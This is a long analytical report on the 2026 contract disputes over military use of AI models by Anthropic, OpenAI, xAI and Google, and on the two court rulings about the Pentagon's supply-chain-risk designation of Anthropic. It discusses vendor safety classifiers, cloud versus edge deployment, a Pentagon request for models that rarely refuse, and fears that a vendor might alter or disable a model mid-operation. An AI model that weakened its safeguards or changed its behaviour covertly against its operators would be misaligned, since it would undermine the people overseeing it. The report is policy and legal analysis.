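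OpenAI argues that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today," so the Pentagon cannot loosen the restrictions by rewriting its rules. The published extracts give this some support because they cite the January 2023 date of the weapons directive, but they do so in the testing requirement. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, and nothing in the extracts expressly freezes the rules. Even if the rules were frozen, the directive would still permit autonomous weapons.

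On surveillance, the first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers might not count as private, and these were the records Anthropic had been arguing about on Friday. After a public backlash, Altman went back to Michael, and on Monday, March 2, OpenAI published additional language that the two sides had agreed on but not formally signed.

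The revision bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals." The Pentagon accepts that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of them, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information." This is a real restriction because the government can lawfully buy such records. A Pentagon lawyer might still argue that the clause's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws," limit it to surveillance that is already illegal, but the sentence about purchased data would then have very little effect.

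Some observers told Metz that the Pentagon had now given OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic, which they took as a sign of political motives. That is mostly fair, but the terms differed. Anthropic reportedly wanted the Pentagon not to use Claude on the commercial data at all, whereas OpenAI's clause depends on the user's purpose. If an analyst searched a purchased file of phone locations for a foreign agent, and the file included a million Americans, OpenAI's clause would probably allow the search because the analyst would not be deliberately tracking those Americans. Legal experts raised a similar objection, telling Metz that the Pentagon could inadvertently collect Americans' data while monitoring foreigners and then analyze it.

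OpenAI's terms were stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the system without a new agreement. Anthropic had been willing to let the NSA use Claude. But the Pentagon's assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted, and a later agreement could reverse it.

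### The safeguards outside the contract

OpenAI's stronger argument was that it had safeguards beyond the Pentagon's promises. It runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, including classifiers that check for prohibited uses. It can update these classifiers, and it says they let it verify independently that nobody is crossing its red lines. It also has engineers with security clearances working with the government and safety researchers "in the loop." Anthropic had nothing comparable for Claude Gov, whose risk scores it could not see. OpenAI's complaint that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies was therefore a reasonable criticism of Anthropic.

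OpenAI did not agree to put its models on "edge devices," meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board because it could not rely on a connection to a distant data center. Anthropic had considered and rejected a similar arrangement, according to Hvylya, which relays a report in The Atlantic. A source familiar with the talks said Anthropic saw the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient," because modern drones can belong to networks that include cloud data centers. A model in a data center could, for example, study a drone's video and send back a target's coordinates, though this would be slower and less dependable than running the model on the drone.

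Safety software makes mistakes too, and breaches can be hard to recognize. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Metz that people may disagree about whether a particular use amounts to mass surveillance. Even if a breach were clear, OpenAI could only cancel the service and sue for damages, not compel the Pentagon to comply. Anthropic would have faced the same problem enforcing its two limits.

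Outsiders cannot check most of this. In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract and was in effect asking the public to trust it. The Intercept later sued for the documents and published its findings in September in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The February 27 amendment does provide for OpenAI engineers to work with military units, including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. But the government blacked out the entire section called "System Oversight," which might show how much OpenAI can see.

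Another document suggested that the Pentagon wanted fewer safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that it described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates." The wording came from a version of OpenAI's contract that predated the classified-use deal, and a separate document shows that the company agreed on February 6 to an expanded contract with the same version number. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said that it was not the final version. The Pentagon had not released the correct text when the article appeared. The episode is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but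 it does little to show that OpenAI agreed.

### Amodei's leaked memo

Amodei criticized the deal most harshly in an internal message to Anthropic staff on February 27, which the news site The Information published on March 4. He called the safety layer that OpenAI had reportedly agreed on with the Pentagon "safety theater," and much of the two sides' messaging "just straight up lies." He said the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic for not supporting Trump, backing AI regulation and holding to its red lines.

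The next day Amodei apologized for its tone. He said he had written it within hours of the two directives and the OpenAI announcement, that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views," and that it was out of date. He did not address its individual claims. When he wrote it, OpenAI had not published any of the contract or added the clause on purchased data, so he had little evidence for his "theater" judgment. Michael later cited the article in court as a reason for distrusting Anthropic. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the article came out the day after Hegseth finalized the designation, and found no evidence that officials had known of the message earlier.

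Altman told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal on Friday. He said the company had been trying to calm the dispute, but the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy." A Pentagon official told Axios that the revised contract showed the fight with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas." On March 7, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got."

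### The other companies' terms

Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's demand. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on February 23 that the company had signed an agreement covering its Grok model. *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that xAI had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard. Lewin praised Musk for promising not to "pull the plug" on government systems. The contract papers released for xAI and Google contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, but the government had not yet produced either company's classified-use agreement, so it is too early to conclude that those agreements lack one.

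Google signed a deal on April 27 to allow its AI in classified military work, despite protests from its researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* gives the reported terms. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose," and Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control," but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. These terms are weaker than those of OpenAI's deal, which left OpenAI in control of its safety software.

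Michael had said in March that he wanted every supplier on the "same exact terms." The published and reported wording suggests that each supplier accepted lawful use as the starting point, but with different exceptions. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* later listed eight companies that had agreed to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them. The Pentagon said it would avoid becoming locked in to any one supplier.

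## Two court cases with opposite results, March to December 2026

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, 2026, because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. He signed two letters on March 3, according to the law firm Jones Walker. One relied on Section 3252, a defense procurement law from 2011, and the other on Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies across the federal government.

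Challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 law lets an excluded supplier go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law before Judge Rita Lin in California, where it also challenged the presidential directive and the Hegseth directive.

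### What the two laws cover

The definitions of supply chain risk look alike, but they differ in a few important words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
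| What they might do it to | A national security system | A "covered article," which includes most information technology |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the article's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

If Anthropic openly trained its next model to refuse to pick targets unless a person makes the decision, the Pentagon could use Section 3252 only by showing that Anthropic is an adversary and that the announced refusal subverts a military system. Under Section 4713, it would need to show only that someone may "manipulate" how the product works so as to "deny" one of its functions. The central question in the Washington case became whether a supplier manipulates its own product by openly building limits into it.

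Both laws require notice to Congress and a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Under Section 3252 the secretary must consult procurement officials, and the Pentagon's rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but nobody has to warn the supplier. Section 4713 requires a warning and gives the supplier 30 days to respond, unless the head of the agency finds an urgent national security need to act first. Hegseth relied on that exception.

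Section 3252 applies only to national security systems and the technology that goes into them, while Section 4713 applies more broadly to an agency's technology purchases, including work by subcontractors. Neither section lets the Pentagon stop a contractor from using Claude in unrelated business.

### The Michael memo

The Pentagon's reasons for both designations came largely from the four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, the first business day after Hegseth's post. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "drift," in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party."

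Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations. By his account, Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and demanded a role in approving operations. It had then used the talks for public relations, become "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned a military use of Claude. These are mostly complaints about a difficult negotiating partner. The government never identified any attempt by Anthropic to interfere with a military operation.

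On March 17 Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. That risk is a more serious worry, since testers can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

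### The March injunction and the refused stay

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked both directives and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other suppliers. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

In Washington, however, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 designation during the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes their order. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm," but described this as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." They weighed that risk against the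 danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict."

Acting attorney general Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* objected that the judges had not endorsed Hegseth's action. That is correct, because they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and moved the argument up to May 19. But the order kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts for the time being. National Review also noted reports that the administration was complying with Lin's injunction and letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude.

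### Claude during the litigation

The "active military conflict" was the war with Iran, which began on February 28, the day after the two directives. Claude's role in the war is poorly documented. Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said humans made the final decisions.

The most serious questions concern a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that Palantir's Maven system had helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and the system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Press reports citing US officials attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

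In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei, commenting on the strike, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. His uncertainty is plausible, since Anthropic cannot see what military users ask the model. If a person approved the strike, Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have applied, whatever Claude contributed.

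Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports that Anthropic filed in court, NASA and the Pentagon's own National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

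Lin thought the cooperation was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. An agency might reasonably use a distrusted supplier's tool under close control if the tool were good enough, but the government gave her no evidence that it had reasoned this way.

### Judge Lin's judgment of August 27

Both sides asked Lin to decide the case on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the July hearing live for the legal site Lawfare. Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

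On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government argued that a contract negotiation involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been arguing in public about how the government should use AI. As evidence of motive, she cited Hegseth's condemnation of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric," and the Michael memo, which criticized the company for choosing to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon. No one had called the two limits a security risk during the first two years they were in force.

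The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. She cited the government's statement that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights," which suggested that signing the contract would not have spared Anthropic. This part of her reasoning is less convincing, because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare Anthropic if it signed, and Michael was still trying to close a deal on March 4.

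Lin's due process ruling has firmer support. The Constitution generally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before it both damages the company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the Section 3252 designation only after it sued. Hearing from Anthropic earlier could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about the company's access to deployed models. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting without notice, since the Pentagon controlled when any new version of Claude went into use.

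She also held that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition. She read the law as targeting "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms," so asking questions or being stubborn does not make a supplier an adversary.

The Pentagon had made other mistakes under the same law. Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to show that anyone had studied them. He did not discuss any in his six identical letters to congressional committees, although the law required him to. One obvious option was to end the contract in the ordinary way, with the help Anthropic had offered. Government lawyers said this would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael had not raised that problem in his memo. The under secretary for intelligence should have written the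 required risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

By then the government had given up a good deal of ground:

- It conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic.
- It said that Anthropic's real-time access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern."
- It admitted procedural errors under Section 3252 but argued that they were harmless.

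Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic had only mentioned the relevant laws in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked the authority. Some claims against individual agencies also failed, because those agencies had done nothing or taken only interim steps. Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and the Hegseth directive, and found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. The Pentagon could still end its contracts lawfully and choose other suppliers.

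Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who backed the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end a court's review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin allowed, but it does not show that the supplier is a saboteur.

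### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

The Washington judges had shown their leanings at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried the model was "still unpredictable" and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision. Four months later, Katsas and Rao upheld the Section 4713 designation and Henderson dissented.

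Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length. He saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but held that Section 4713, enacted in 2018, does not require a bad motive because only the company's conduct matters. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and he found that this was enough to count as manipulation.

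This also answered Anthropic's point that it has no remote "kill switch." The Pentagon could keep an old model that Anthropic cannot alter, but the model would soon be outdated, and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Katsas was right that the Pentagon depends on future versions, but it can test each one and refuse to install it. Its dependence therefore gives Anthropic bargaining power more than a means of secret attack.

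The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than take milder measures. The alternative was to examine every possible use of Claude by every main contractor, which would have caused delay and expense.

The majority did not think the lack of advance notice had harmed Anthropic. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could not show an earlier hearing would have helped, since it had "already mounted a failed challenge." It also held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic's side afterward. Anthropic had argued that the urgency was hard to believe when the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. That argument has some merit, although replacing software during a war takes time even when the danger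 is real.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is constitutionally protected speech. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Henderson argued that "manipulate," read together with the nearby terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," means intentionally subversive and deceptive acts and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this appears to be a mistake, since her quoted words argue the opposite.

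The majority has a real textual argument, because in 2018 Congress used "any person" and "manipulate" where the older law had "adversary" and "subvert." But if any deliberate change that denies a function is enough, the word "maliciously" has little purpose. The reading is also very broad, since every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

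### How far the two laws explain the results

The different definitions explain much of the conflict between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. A judge could hold, without contradiction, that Anthropic is not an adversary bent on subversion but is a person who manipulates its product.

The definitions cannot explain why the courts disagreed about speech, because both applied the same First Amendment. They disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by military contractors, which both went far beyond replacing a supplier and looked more like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Even so, the judges drew opposite conclusions about motive from much of the same history. The February ultimatum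 is strong evidence for the majority's view that the contract term was decisive. It also suggests that Hegseth used the designation as leverage, which fits poorly with a finding about security.

The judges also disagreed about how much proof the Pentagon needed. Both laws require a finding that milder measures are not reasonably available. Lin wanted evidence that somebody had considered such measures, while the majority in the other case accepted the argument for cutting ties completely. She said that even "maximum deference" could not support a fear of sabotage with no articulable basis. The majority was more willing to let the secretary judge the risks of a new and unpredictable technology.

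The two rulings also differ on notice. Lin relied on *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit's own August ruling about a company that the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. The court said it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond beforehand would have made no difference. The majority in the Anthropic case had more than a presumption to rely on, because Anthropic had responded after the decision and lost. But by then Anthropic was asking Hegseth to reverse a decision he had publicly called final.

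### The rehearing petition and the position in December

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's judgment and earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

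Full-court rehearings are rare, but on November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that this one was likely. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December.

At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had paused the government's appeal of the March injunction in the California case to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The government would have to challenge the August judgment separately.

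In early December, the Section 3252 designation was void and the Section 4713 designation was in force. The Pentagon had said in the autumn that it no longer used Anthropic's products. If Anthropic won before the full court, the ruling could remove the remaining designation, but it would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again.
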